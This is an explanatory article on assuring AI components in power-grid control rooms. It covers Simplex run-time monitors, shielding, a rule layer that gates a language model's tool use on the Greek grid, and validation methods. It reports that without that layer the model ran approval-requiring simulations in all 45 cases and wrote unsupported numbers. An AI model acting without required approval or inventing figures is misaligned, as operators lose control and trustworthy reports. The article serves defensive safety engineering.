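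There is little published evidence on how closely human analysts agree. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) observes that different people may draw different control structures for the same system, which affects the rest of the analysis. The paper does not test this with several analysts, but it suggests that standard modelling steps and a minimum list of items to consider make results more repeatable. A sensible precaution is for two teams to draw the control structure separately and compare their versions before going further.

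A more basic objection is that nobody can show such an analysis to be complete. The team can overlook a command, or a situation in which it becomes dangerous, even if every unsafe command fits one of the four categories that Leveson and Thomas call "provably complete". In the controlled experiment, participants using STPA missed more than half of the expected results. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help reviewers find gaps.

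Teams can allow for this by having the solver reject plans by default and accept only those it can fully interpret. It will then reject some dangerous plans for reasons nobody foresaw. It will also reject some good ones, so the operator needs another way to relieve the line in time.

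## Limiting what components may do and checking them at run time

No analysis of a design finds every hazard, so engineers also limit what each component can do once the system is running. A run-time check tests a component's output before it takes effect. If the output fails the check, the system switches to a fallback, a simpler mode that engineers trust. Suitable checks and a suitable fallback can make a system safe even if one of its components is unsafe.

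Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, contrast this approach with trying to make the AI itself trustworthy through training, testing and internal guardrails. They prefer to trust the AI as little as possible and to guard it with simpler components. Very high confidence in a component requires a thorough understanding of how it works inside, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. Engineers have long taken a similar approach to bought-in software of uncertain origin.

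The two approaches overlap in practice, because a guard may itself need AI. For example, the guard in a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles. This is less of a problem in control rooms, where meters already report flows and voltages as numbers. But if a switching plan depends on a free-text maintenance note, the rule engine still relies on the language model to interpret the note correctly.

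### Proposing, checking and deciding

In the invented switching-plan system, the language model proposes a plan, the rule engine checks each step, the solver calculates the resulting flows, and the operator decides. The language model has no connection to the breakers. The rule engine and solver can reject a plan but can't carry one out. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls this separating capability from authority. A powerful model can contribute to the system's behaviour, but its authority to affect physical equipment depends on external checks.

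Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with software that sorts a list. A complicated program sorts quickly, but nobody can prove that it always works. A simple program is slower, but engineers have proved it correct. The system runs the complicated program first and checks the result in a single pass through the list. If the result is out of order or late, the simple program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore always correct, regardless of how the complicated program works.

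A correctly ordered list can still be missing items, so Sha supplements the order check with a component that lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, change or delete them. The switching-plan system needs a similar safeguard, because a plan that disconnects the hospital can satisfy every general switching rule. The checker therefore also needs the operator's own conditions, and it shouldn't get them from the language model. The operator could instead select protected customers on a form that goes straight to the solver.

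This division of work suits tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It works badly when nobody can state precisely what makes an answer acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard can't detect an error without well-defined safety requirements. A program can test whether any line exceeds its rating, but not whether a summary mentions everything the operator needs to know.

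### How the Simplex architecture works

A sorted list is either right or wrong, but nobody can always tell in advance whether a command to a machine is the right one. Sha's solution is to ask only whether the machine could still recover afterwards. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and gives the rest the benefit of the doubt. This is the basis of the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its main parts:

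- The primary controller does the job well but may be unsafe. It can be a neural network, complex software or a person.
- The backup controller is the fallback. It does something simple that keeps the system safe, such as braking.
- The monitor watches for approaching violations of the safety limits.
- The decision logic chooses which controller's command reaches the equipment.

The switch to the backup controller has to happen while recovery is still possible. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall is travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it is within the safety limits, but no brakes could stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state within the limits, from the smaller safe set, which contains only states from which the backup controller can keep the system within the limits from then on. For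 a car at distance *d* from a wall, with speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*, the safe set contains the states where *v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

The switching rule then works as follows:

1. Read the current state *x* and the primary controller's command *u*.
2. Use a model of the system, *F*, to predict the next state, *F*(*x*, *u*).
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, carry out *u*.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's command.

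If the system starts in the safe set, it never leaves that set, whatever the primary controller does. This is because a command that passes step 3 leads to another state in the safe set, and so does the backup command, by the definition of the set.

Calculating the safe set beforehand can be impractical for a complicated system. The monitor can instead simulate what the backup controller would do from the predicted state. It passes the command only if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a small region already known to be safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup controller. If that controller fails to find a new safe path, the system can follow the last one that passed. In one case study, the method prevented collisions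 in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

The same reasoning applies to line overloads. In an invented example, the flow on line A rises by at most 2 MW a minute, and the fallback is a standard redispatch that stops the rise five minutes after the operator orders it. At 395 MW the line is within its 400 MW rating, but the flow could reach 405 MW before the redispatch takes effect. The operator therefore has to order the redispatch by the time the flow reaches 390 MW.

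A real monitor needs a larger margin because it checks only at intervals. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), designers commonly base this margin on the fastest possible rate of change and the time between checks. Checking once a minute adds 2 MW to the margin. If the meter may also read 3 MW too low, the switching limit becomes 400 − 2 × (5 + 1) − 3 = 385 MW.

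In May 2016, a Simplex system saved an F-16 after its student pilot lost consciousness during a tight turn over Arizona. The plane fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the plane less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the primary controller in this case, and the software needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

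Zheng and colleagues also describe shielding, in which the system rejects or modifies individual actions and leaves the primary controller in charge instead of handing full control to the backup controller. For example, a rule engine acts as a shield when it rejects one switching step and prompts the language model for another.

Near the edge of the safe set, a system may alternate rapidly between normal operation and intervention, which engineers call chattering. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switching between controllers and describe filters that intervene more smoothly, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chattering as a drawback of safety filters. In a control room, a plan could pass, fail and pass again as a meter reading fluctuates by 1 MW. One solution is to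 stay in the fallback until a stated condition is met, such as the operator's decision to resume.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof applies to the model *F*, so it doesn't hold if the real system behaves differently. Suppose cloud cuts solar output, and the flow on line A rises by 4 MW a minute instead of 2. The monitor orders the redispatch at 385 MW, as designed, but the flow could still reach 409 MW. Engineers can allow for this by planning for a range of disturbances instead of a single prediction. Planning for 4 MW a minute would lower the limit to 373 MW, and the utility would lose some of the line's capacity even on ordinary days.

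The inputs also have to be true. Zheng and colleagues warn that reasoning can be formally correct but rely on a physically wrong model of the world. The designers of Auto GCAS had to prevent a failed navigation unit from making the plane roll upside down and pull towards the ground. A separate monitor can check for missing signals, stale readings and values outside a reasonable range, but it would probably not detect a meter that is wrong by a plausible amount. It also cannot check anything that the interfaces leave out, such as the age of the network layout.

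The check and the fallback must also finish in time, and faults in the untrusted component must not be able to corrupt them. Sha lists both among the properties engineers need to verify. If the language model and the solver share a computer, a long series of requests from the model could delay the solver. A rule engine offers little protection if the language model can edit its rules.

Finally, the fallback has to be safe in the state where the system needs it. The redispatch on line A is useless if the generator it relies on is out for maintenance. Auto GCAS does not start its manoeuvre during aerial refuelling or when the plane is flying too slowly, and in the latter case it alerts the pilot. A control-room tool should likewise show the operator when its fallback is unavailable.

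The fallback therefore determines how much freedom the primary controller can have. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the plane within the conditions the simpler one can handle. Jäger and colleagues explain that a Simplex system becomes more restrictive when engineers can certify only a small safe region for the fallback. Their design switches between several fallbacks to enlarge that region, and it remained safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

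Some conditions are hard to derive from a model, such as how uncertain a forecast can be before the system should stop using it. Developers may set such a threshold from test results. Zheng and colleagues consider this useful evidence but not a formal guarantee.

### When the output is advice

A power grid has to keep running, whereas a train or car can stop. A system that only gives advice also has no control to hand over. If the switching-plan system rejects its own plan, the simplest fallback is to show the operator no plan. That isn't necessarily safe, because line A is still heading for overload and the operator has lost the minutes spent waiting.

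For recovery to remain possible, the operator must then have enough time left to act. Suppose the operator needs 12 minutes to prepare a plan without the AI, and the plan needs five minutes to take effect. With 30 minutes' warning, if the AI has no acceptable plan, the display must show this within the first 13 minutes. The language model can use those minutes to revise rejected plans, but a timer outside the model has to end the attempts. The longest searches that Konjicija and Peleš recorded took nearly ten minutes, so there would be time for only one that long.

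A standard plan prepared by engineers for each important line would be a better fallback than a blank screen, but the solver would still need to check it against the current grid. The last plan that passed could also be used if no breaker has moved and no forecast has changed much since. All these fallbacks depend on operators still being able to work without the AI's help, which only tests with operators can establish.

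A plan should also allow for recovery if one of its steps fails. In the plan to move a substation from line A to line C, the two lines stay joined if the second breaker sticks. The solver should check that the grid can remain in that state for a while, and the plan should include a way to reverse the first step.

### A language-model assistant on the Greek grid

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built and tested this kind of architecture for grid operators. It runs on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a computer model that uses real measurements and has 35 buses (points where lines connect) and 46 lines. The operator asks a question in ordinary language. A language model then chooses from nine tools, which include data retrieval and power-flow simulation, and fills in details such as the date.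 A layer of conventional software between the model and the tools enforces four rules:

- Only tools on an approved list can run.
- No request can exceed a set number of steps, normally five.
- No tool with side effects can run without the operator's approval.
- Every number in the results comes from the tools or from the checked details of the request.

Each approval works only once and expires after five minutes. It applies only to the tool and details that the operator saw, so the model can't obtain approval for one simulation and run another. To keep the model from writing numbers itself, the layer gives it each result as a labelled fact, such as F1. The model writes only the label, and the layer inserts the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number anyway, the layer withholds the answer and displays a standard summary of the results. If a power-flow calculation fails, the software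 reports the result as unavailable rather than as zero violations, which could falsely reassure the operator.

The benchmark contains 118 tasks, including routine questions, malformed requests, missing data and failed services. The main model, the fairly small Mistral-Nemo 12B, attempted each task five times. It selected the right tool in 96.5 percent of the runs that tested this. It completed the task in 93.7 percent of all 590 runs and broke no rules in any of them. In a separate comparison of four models, the success rate ranged from 89.8 to 94.1 percent, and none of the 1,416 runs broke a rule.

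Some tasks simulated attacks through the operator's requests, the data or the supporting services. A few of these runs failed their task, but none broke a rule. The tests assumed that an attacker could not tamper with the layer itself.

Mylonas and colleagues also compared the full system with a version without the layer and a version that used a simple rule-based program instead of the language model. They ran each version 354 times.

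| | Full system | Without the layer | Without the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that executed an action without the required approval | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers in which the data supported every number | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 (39.2%) | 199 of 199 |
| Routine tasks completed | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 | 144 of 186 |

Without the layer, the model executed the action in all 45 runs that required approval. This shows that the protection came from the layer and not from the model's own behaviour. It doesn't show that the model was unusually likely to act unsafely, because that version had no approval step to follow.

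The researchers removed the summaries, the fact labels and the other controls together, so the fall to 39.2 percent has several causes. In another test on numerical tasks, they disabled only the summaries and the check on the final answer, and 9 of 132 answers contained unsupported numbers. The layer added 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request, compared with about two seconds for the language model, so speed is no reason to leave it out.

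The rules don't ensure that the model requests the right data from the tools. The main model made incorrect requests in 11 runs. Five used the wrong source, such as a forecast of generation instead of load, three used the wrong hour, two the wrong date and one the wrong number of records. Every number in the resulting answers still had a valid origin. An operator who asked about 4 p.m. could therefore receive a correctly calculated flow for 3 p.m. without any rule being broken.

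Approval has a similar weakness. In three runs, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request named two. The approval rule was followed, as nothing ran without approval. However, test software played the operator, so the study can't show whether a person would have noticed that the proposal omitted a line. The actions requiring approval were simulations and forecasts, and none operated a breaker.

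Mylonas and colleagues argue that a wrong request is visible because every answer displays its source and time. This improves on free text, but it helps only operators who read the labels. The researchers plan to test this with operators and to add a list of easily confused sources that would make the software ask a question before retrieving data. The model still writes the text around the numbers, so a correct flow value could appear beside an unjustified claim that the grid is secure.

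A number can also come from a valid source and still be physically wrong. The digital twin divides the country's measured total load equally among its 20 load points. Real demand is less even, so the calculated flow on a particular line may be far from the true flow.

None of the 1,416 runs had a violation. If the runs were independent, this would put the true violation rate below about 1 in 470 with 95 percent confidence. But many runs repeated the same task, so the evidence is weaker than that, and Mylonas and colleagues apply this limit only to their benchmark. The better reason to trust the rules is that every action must pass through code the model can't bypass. Mylonas and colleagues suggest formally verifying that code as a next step.

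### When the proposer and checker share an error

Putting a checker after an unreliable component seems to make the pair far more reliable than either alone. In an invented example, 1 in 100 of the language model's plans is unsafe, and the checker misses 1 in 100 unsafe plans. If the errors are independent, an unsafe plan reaches the operator once in every 10,000 plans.

Now suppose a tenth of the unsafe plans result from an outdated model of the grid, and the checker uses the same model. It treats the same closed breaker as open, so it passes all of these plans. It still misses 1 in 100 of the others. The probability that a plan is unsafe and passes the check is

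0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109,

or about 1 in 900. At 1,000 plans a year, the operator would receive about one unsafe plan every year instead of one every ten years.

The next table shows what would improve this result.

| Unsafe plans due to the shared grid model | Checker's miss rate for other unsafe plans | Plans that are unsafe and pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
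| 10% | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 900 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 990 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 5,000 |

Making the checker ten times better at detecting other errors barely helps. Even a checker that caught all of them would let through 1 unsafe plan in 1,000, as would any number of extra checkers using the same grid model. Reducing the shared errors helps much more. The utility could give the checker breaker positions directly from the equipment, or have it compare calculated flows with meter readings before it accepts any plan.

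Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem. If the testers always load an up-to-date grid model, they will measure a miss rate of 1 percent for unsafe plans, but in service the rate would be 10.9 percent. The operator might not catch the unsafe plans that the checker misses either, because the control-room display may show the same outdated grid.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diverse safeguards in several layers. To judge how much protection these layers add, an assessor has to trace where each one gets its data.

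### What the safeguards cost

A strict checker rejects some safe plans. Suppose the checker with the shared grid model also rejects 5 percent of safe plans. Out of 1,000 plans, 10 are unsafe and the checker catches about 9 of them, but it also rejects about 50 safe ones. More than five in six rejected plans are therefore safe, and operators may start bypassing the checker.

The developers of Auto GCAS took this risk seriously. One pilot said that a single false manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The requirements therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and pilots can switch the system off or reduce its safety margins. The developers also asked pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt it was necessary. They concluded from the results that a manoeuvre would not be a nuisance if it began with less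 than 1.5 seconds to spare.

Intervening that late works for a fighter jet with a fast, well-tested recovery. A grid operator needs minutes to respond, so a control-room checker has to intervene earlier and accept more false alarms. A refusal can also cause harm, as it did when the UK's flight-planning software shut down in 2023.

Rules may also fail to fit new situations. After a severe storm, every available plan might briefly overload some line, and a checker that rejects them all would leave the operator without help when they most need it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also to cross a prohibited boundary. The system may avoid the ground first, even if the aircraft then crosses the boundary. A grid checker could likewise rank the rejected plans by their worst violation and let the operator authorise one, with a record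 of the reason. The language model must not be able to use this override.

Other situations have no rule. Zheng and colleagues call this the specification bottleneck, because safety requirements are scattered across regulations, procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. Language models can help turn these requirements into formal rules, but people and conventional tools need to check each draft for translation errors.

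The safeguards also make the system more complex, because every monitor, switch and fallback is another part that can fail, that engineers have to test and that an attacker might exploit. Monitors need checking too, but a second monitor added to check the first would itself need checking. Advocates of Simplex instead keep the switching logic and fallback simple enough to verify thoroughly.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance if a simple controller could meet the requirements. Nuclear regulators likewise prefer the simplest technology. In the Greek study, the rule-based program completed 28 fewer of the 186 routine tasks than the full system and broke no rules. It failed mainly on tasks that needed more than one tool. A utility that rarely needs such tasks might reasonably do without the language model.

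## Validating each kind of component

Each kind of component needs its own tests, because run-time checks limit the harm a component can do but don't show how often it is wrong. A utility needs to know these error rates because a language model whose plans keep failing the checks doesn't help the operator, and no later check would catch an error by the rule engine or solver.

| Component | Main tests | What to measure | How a good result can mislead |
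|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecasts for later periods and unusual conditions | Error, calibration, and how often the true value falls within the stated range | Ordinary hours dominate the average |
| Causal | Patterns the graph implies, interventions, hidden causes | Error in the predicted effect of an action | A model with its arrows reversed can predict just as well |
| Symbolic | Search for contradictions and gaps, proof, expert review | Conflicts, uncovered cases, properties proved | The software may implement the wrong rules perfectly |
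| Generative | Repeats, rewordings, comparison with source data, requests it should refuse | Share of scenarios in which every answer is right | One correct answer may be luck |

### Predictive components

Developers should test a forecaster on data from after its training period. If they pick test hours at random, most test readings will have training readings shortly before and after them. The forecaster can then score well by interpolating between those readings, which it can't do in service because the later reading doesn't exist yet.

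Validators of a predictive component should also hold out whole operating regimes, such as heatwaves, storms and outages of a neighbouring line, and report the error for each. In an invented example, the forecaster for line A is off by an average of 7 MW in 8,670 ordinary hours of the year and 30 MW in the 90 hours when the parallel line is out. The average over the year is 7.2 MW, which hides the larger errors in the hours when the operator is most likely to need a switching plan.

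To test calibration, an assessor groups the forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the predicted event occurred in each group. If the forecaster gave a 31 percent chance of overload on 200 separate occasions, about 62 overloads should have followed. If the 31 percent figure were accurate, the count would usually fall between 49 and 75, so 95 overloads would show that the forecaster understates the risk.

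Good calibration alone isn't enough. Overloads occurred in 13.9 percent of hours in the invented redispatch logs, so a program that gave a 13.9 percent chance every hour would be perfectly calibrated but useless. We can detect this with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if an overload occurred and 0 if not. Lower is better, and the useless program would score 0.12. A forecaster worth installing has to score well below that on the same hours.

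### Prediction intervals and shift

The forecast of 395 MW with a standard deviation of 10 MW gives a reliable range only if the errors follow a normal distribution. Conformal prediction avoids that assumption by using the forecaster's own past errors:

1. Set aside *n* past forecasts that played no part in training.
2. Calculate the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90 percent coverage, take the error at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and call it *q*.
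4. Report each new forecast as a range from *q* below to *q* above.

With 99 past forecasts, *q* is the 90th smallest error. If the new error arises in the same way as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than *q*. This works for any forecaster, though a bad one produces ranges too wide to be useful.

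A line risks exceeding its rating only when the flow is above the forecast, so a grid operator would rank signed errors and use an upper limit. Suppose only 5 percent of past flows exceeded the forecast by 21 MW or more. Replacing the normal distribution's 16.45 MW margin with 21 MW lowers the highest acceptable forecast for line A from about 383.5 MW to 379 MW.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new data together would not change their joint probability. Grid data often violate this because errors cluster during heatwaves, and a new solar park can make last year's errors irrelevant.

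Even when the assumption holds, the 90 percent is an average over all conditions. If one day in ten is stormy, a range that contains the true flow on 95 percent of calm days but only 45 percent of stormy days still has 90 percent coverage overall. Developers can calculate *q* separately for each regime, but rare regimes may have too little data. A 95 percent range needs at least 19 past errors from the regime, and a 99.9 percent range needs at least 999. Some versions of the method keep long-run coverage near the target by widening the range after every miss, but by then the operator has already received the bad forecasts.

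A shift detector warns when new data no longer resemble the old. It can compare the distribution of each input with the training data, or train a classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones. If the classifier does much better than chance, the inputs have changed. The classifier can also detect unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, such as high solar output with very low demand, which comparing one input at a time would miss.

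Neither method works when the inputs look normal but their relationship to the outcome has changed. For example, if a utility changes a transformer's settings, the same weather and demand produce a different flow on line A. Only the forecast errors reveal this. A 30-minute flow forecast can be checked half an hour later, but it might take years to collect enough outcomes to check a model that predicts transformer failures.

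The detector needs its own validation. Developers can replay data from the weeks after a known change, such as the opening of the solar park, and measure how long the alarm takes. They should also count false alarms. If the detector tests 200 inputs every day and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, operators will see about two a day and soon stop reading them. Zou adds that a driverless car has to both detect a change in visibility or road conditions and work out what it means for safe operation. A shift alarm in a control room likewise needs a defined response, such as a wider safety margin or a switch to the fallback.

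### Causal components

Accurate prediction doesn't validate a causal model. If two quantities have a correlation of 0.8 and are both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a model in which the first causes the second fits the data exactly as well as a model in which the second causes the first. But if somebody deliberately changes the second quantity by one unit, the first quantity stays the same in the first model and changes by 0.8 in the other. More passively recorded data on these two quantities alone would not show which model is right.

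A causal graph with three or more variables has some implications that ordinary data can refute. Suppose that, in the graph, an outage on the parallel line raises the flow on line A, which heats the conductor, and the outage has no other connection to the conductor's temperature. The outage and the temperature should be unrelated once an analyst accounts for the flow. If the correlation is 0.6 between outage and flow and 0.8 between flow and temperature, a linear model implies a correlation of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 between outage and temperature.

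If the logs show 0.65 instead, the correlation that remains after accounting for flow is

(0.65 − 0.48) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.35,

so the graph is missing something. The explanation might be that the utility schedules maintenance in the warm months. The season then affects both the outages and the temperature, and belongs in the graph.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. The reversed chain, in which a hot conductor causes the flow and the flow causes the outage, implies the same independence, so it would pass too. Small samples also make passing easier. With 50 observations, a standard test would miss a remaining correlation of 0.2 about seven times in ten. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it can't fail. Shyalika and colleagues' two factory graphs each have 28 pairs of variables. Assuming at most one arrow per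 pair, the sparser graph leaves 13 pairs unconnected and the other leaves eight, so the sparser graph has more implications that data could refute.

Interventions give much stronger evidence. Developers can use the solver to simulate opening the parallel line in a thousand past states of the grid, then compare the change in flow with the causal model's prediction. They should record the size of the error and how often the predicted change has the wrong sign. However, the solver models only electrical laws, so it can't test claims about how power plants or operators respond to the outage.

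Real switching operations include those responses. Planned outages are especially useful because the utility sets their dates months ahead, so their timing depends little on the state of the grid that day. A utility could also choose at random between two remedies that its engineers consider equally safe, though it can't responsibly withhold redispatch from a stressed grid just to measure the effect.

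Where only logs are available, analysts should calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn the result. In stressed hours in the redispatch logs, the overload rate was 50 percent without redispatch and 20 percent with it, a risk ratio of 2.5. A measure called the E-value converts this ratio *R* into the required strength:

*R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)) = 2.5 + √(2.5 × 1.5) ≈ 4.4

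To explain away the whole benefit, a hidden cause would have to be about 4.4 times as common in hours without redispatch and also make overloads about 4.4 times as likely. If either link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

The E-value doesn't show whether such a cause exists, so someone who knows the grid has to consider possible causes. Unlogged phone warnings from a neighbouring utility probably wouldn't qualify. They lead operators to redispatch more often when trouble is likely, which would make redispatch look less effective than it is.

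### Symbolic components

Tests of a rule engine should begin with the rules, which may contradict each other. For example, one rule might require both lines to a hospital to stay connected during a storm warning, while another requires a line to be disconnected while a crew is working on it. If a storm warning arrives during work on a hospital line, no action satisfies both rules. A constraint solver can search for such states.

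Contradictions are also dangerous in proofs, because anything follows from an impossible assumption. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a language model that had to put into formal language the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the false claim became provable.

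*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes software that checks for contradictory assumptions by replacing the conclusion of a proof with an arbitrary one. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The developers added this check after a formal version of a mathematical result turned out to have contradictory assumptions, even though a comparison with the prose original had found it faithful. A utility could check its switching rules in the same way, by trying to prove something absurd from them.

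Coverage is easier to check. Twelve yes-or-no conditions give 4,096 combinations, and a program can look up which rule applies to each. Forty conditions give more than a trillion combinations, too many to check one by one, so developers need a constraint solver. A final rule such as "reject everything else" automatically brings coverage to 100 percent, so developers should also count how many realistic plans reach that rule.

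Engineers can then prove that the software implements the rules. Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof covers every input that meets its assumptions. Such proofs used to take too much work for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the effort at 20 person-years for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about three person-years and 42,000 lines for CompCert, a compiler.

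Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's language model, Claude, wrote the proofs and patched some bugs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, or roughly 1.5 million per library.

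People could not review that much text, and they don't need to. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, trusted checking program rejects any invalid step. Writing proofs is therefore an unusually good use for an unreliable model. People still have to review the statement proved and the assumptions behind it.

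Those assumptions were fairly narrow in Anthropic's project. EconoTimes reports that the proofs cover 239 single-threaded test programs, with inputs under 64 MB, in a model of Linux on RISC-V, a family of processors. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, but don't rule out other bugs. A rule engine that never crashed but approved every plan would satisfy the same kind of property. The utility would need a stronger one, such as "the program approves a plan only if every applicable rule allows it".

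The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more widely used. Other proof work is also starting to take less human effort. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports translating all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another with about two person-days of human effort, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The correct statements already existed in that project. A utility usually has to write them first, so it should expect a smaller reduction in effort, but it can now reasonably request a proof for a compact rule engine from a supplier.

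Assessors should also check that the proof applies to the real program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. The result passed every check, but it was essentially the model published with the original protocol and had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, AI models from leading developers scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on matching the code. One precaution that takes little effort is to run the formal model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. Anthropic's project avoided much of this problem by proving properties of the compiled programs directly.

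A power-flow solver needs numerical tests as well. Verification can show that it reproduces reference cases and that the power entering and leaving each substation balances. Validation requires comparing its results with metered flows on the real grid.

### Whether the rules are right

A proof can't show that the rules express what people want. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that even seL4's expert developers had to revise the formal specification extensively to make it match the behaviour they intended.

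*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write correct specifications for 581 programming problems. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8 percent, and other leading models on 51.1 to 57.8 percent. Newer models probably do better. The models often failed to specify problems they could already solve in code, so programming skill is poor evidence that a model can state requirements correctly.

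Their method of testing a specification would work for switching rules too. It uses four kinds of case, here with invented examples:

| Case | Correct result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accept | A plan with two breakers open for maintenance |
| Invalid input | Reject | A plan that names a breaker that doesn't exist |
| Valid input, right output | Accept | A safe plan with the verdict "approve" |
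| Valid input, wrong output | Reject | A plan that cuts off the hospital, with the verdict "approve" |

Tests of a rule set need both cases it should reject and cases it should accept. A utility that tests only dangerous plans can find rules that are too loose, but it would never discover that its rules also forbid safe plans.

Agarwal and colleagues also used "hacks", inputs that human competitors had designed to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed errors that the official tests missed. For a grid, experienced operators could write plans that obey every written rule but that they would still refuse to carry out. Incident reports would supply more examples.

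Operators are also needed because only someone who understands a rule's purpose can recognise when it has been misinterpreted. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of formal specifications for programs, found wrong interpretations of the original description in 21 problems, constraints that were too strict or too loose in 10, and missing edge cases in four. A search for uncovered cases finds missing edge cases but not misinterpretations.

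### Generative components

A language model can answer a question correctly on one try and get it wrong on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how often this happens on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting mugs in a picture. The researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100 percent when the best of several tries counted. They averaged 85.8 percent when they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on repeated tries.

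These figures don't measure the error rate on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once. Errors in visual perception made up 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the main types as misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Reading a wiring or piping diagram requires judging positions and paths and counting objects correctly, so a system that takes its plant model from an image, as Argonne's PRO-AID can, needs particularly careful testing at that step.

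Small error rates also add up over a long task. Rojas notes that a model with 96 to 98 percent accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks. If errors are independent and uncaught, a model that is 97 percent accurate at each step has less than an even chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake.

To test the switching-plan system, developers could write each scenario in several ways and run each version several times. "Bring line A below 400 MW and keep the hospital supplied" should lead to an acceptable plan as reliably as "Relieve A, but the hospital must not lose power". They could also change the order of the documents or add an irrelevant note. Several different plans may be safe, so developers should check each one with the solver rather than compare the wording. The measure of reliability is the share of scenarios in which every run produced an acceptable plan. At certain settings,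 some models give the same answer every time. Repeated runs then add no information, so developers have to vary the inputs.

A program can check a generated summary against its source data by looking up every breaker name, time and number in the grid database. Omissions are harder to find, but developers can test for them by planting a caveat in a maintenance note, such as "breaker 7 is slow to open", and counting how many summaries mention it.

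Grading the answers with another language model is cheaper than using experts, but less reliable. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, such graders missed 26 percent of the failures found by running the specifications. Experts' answers also need checking. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test than Kelly and colleagues' exam, and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible.

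A model's stated confidence cannot replace any of these tests. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article on the harder test, lists calibration errors of 38 to 51 percent for the four most accurate models as of May 2026. Models may be less overconfident on routine grid data than on such difficult questions, but a utility would have to measure that before relying on it.

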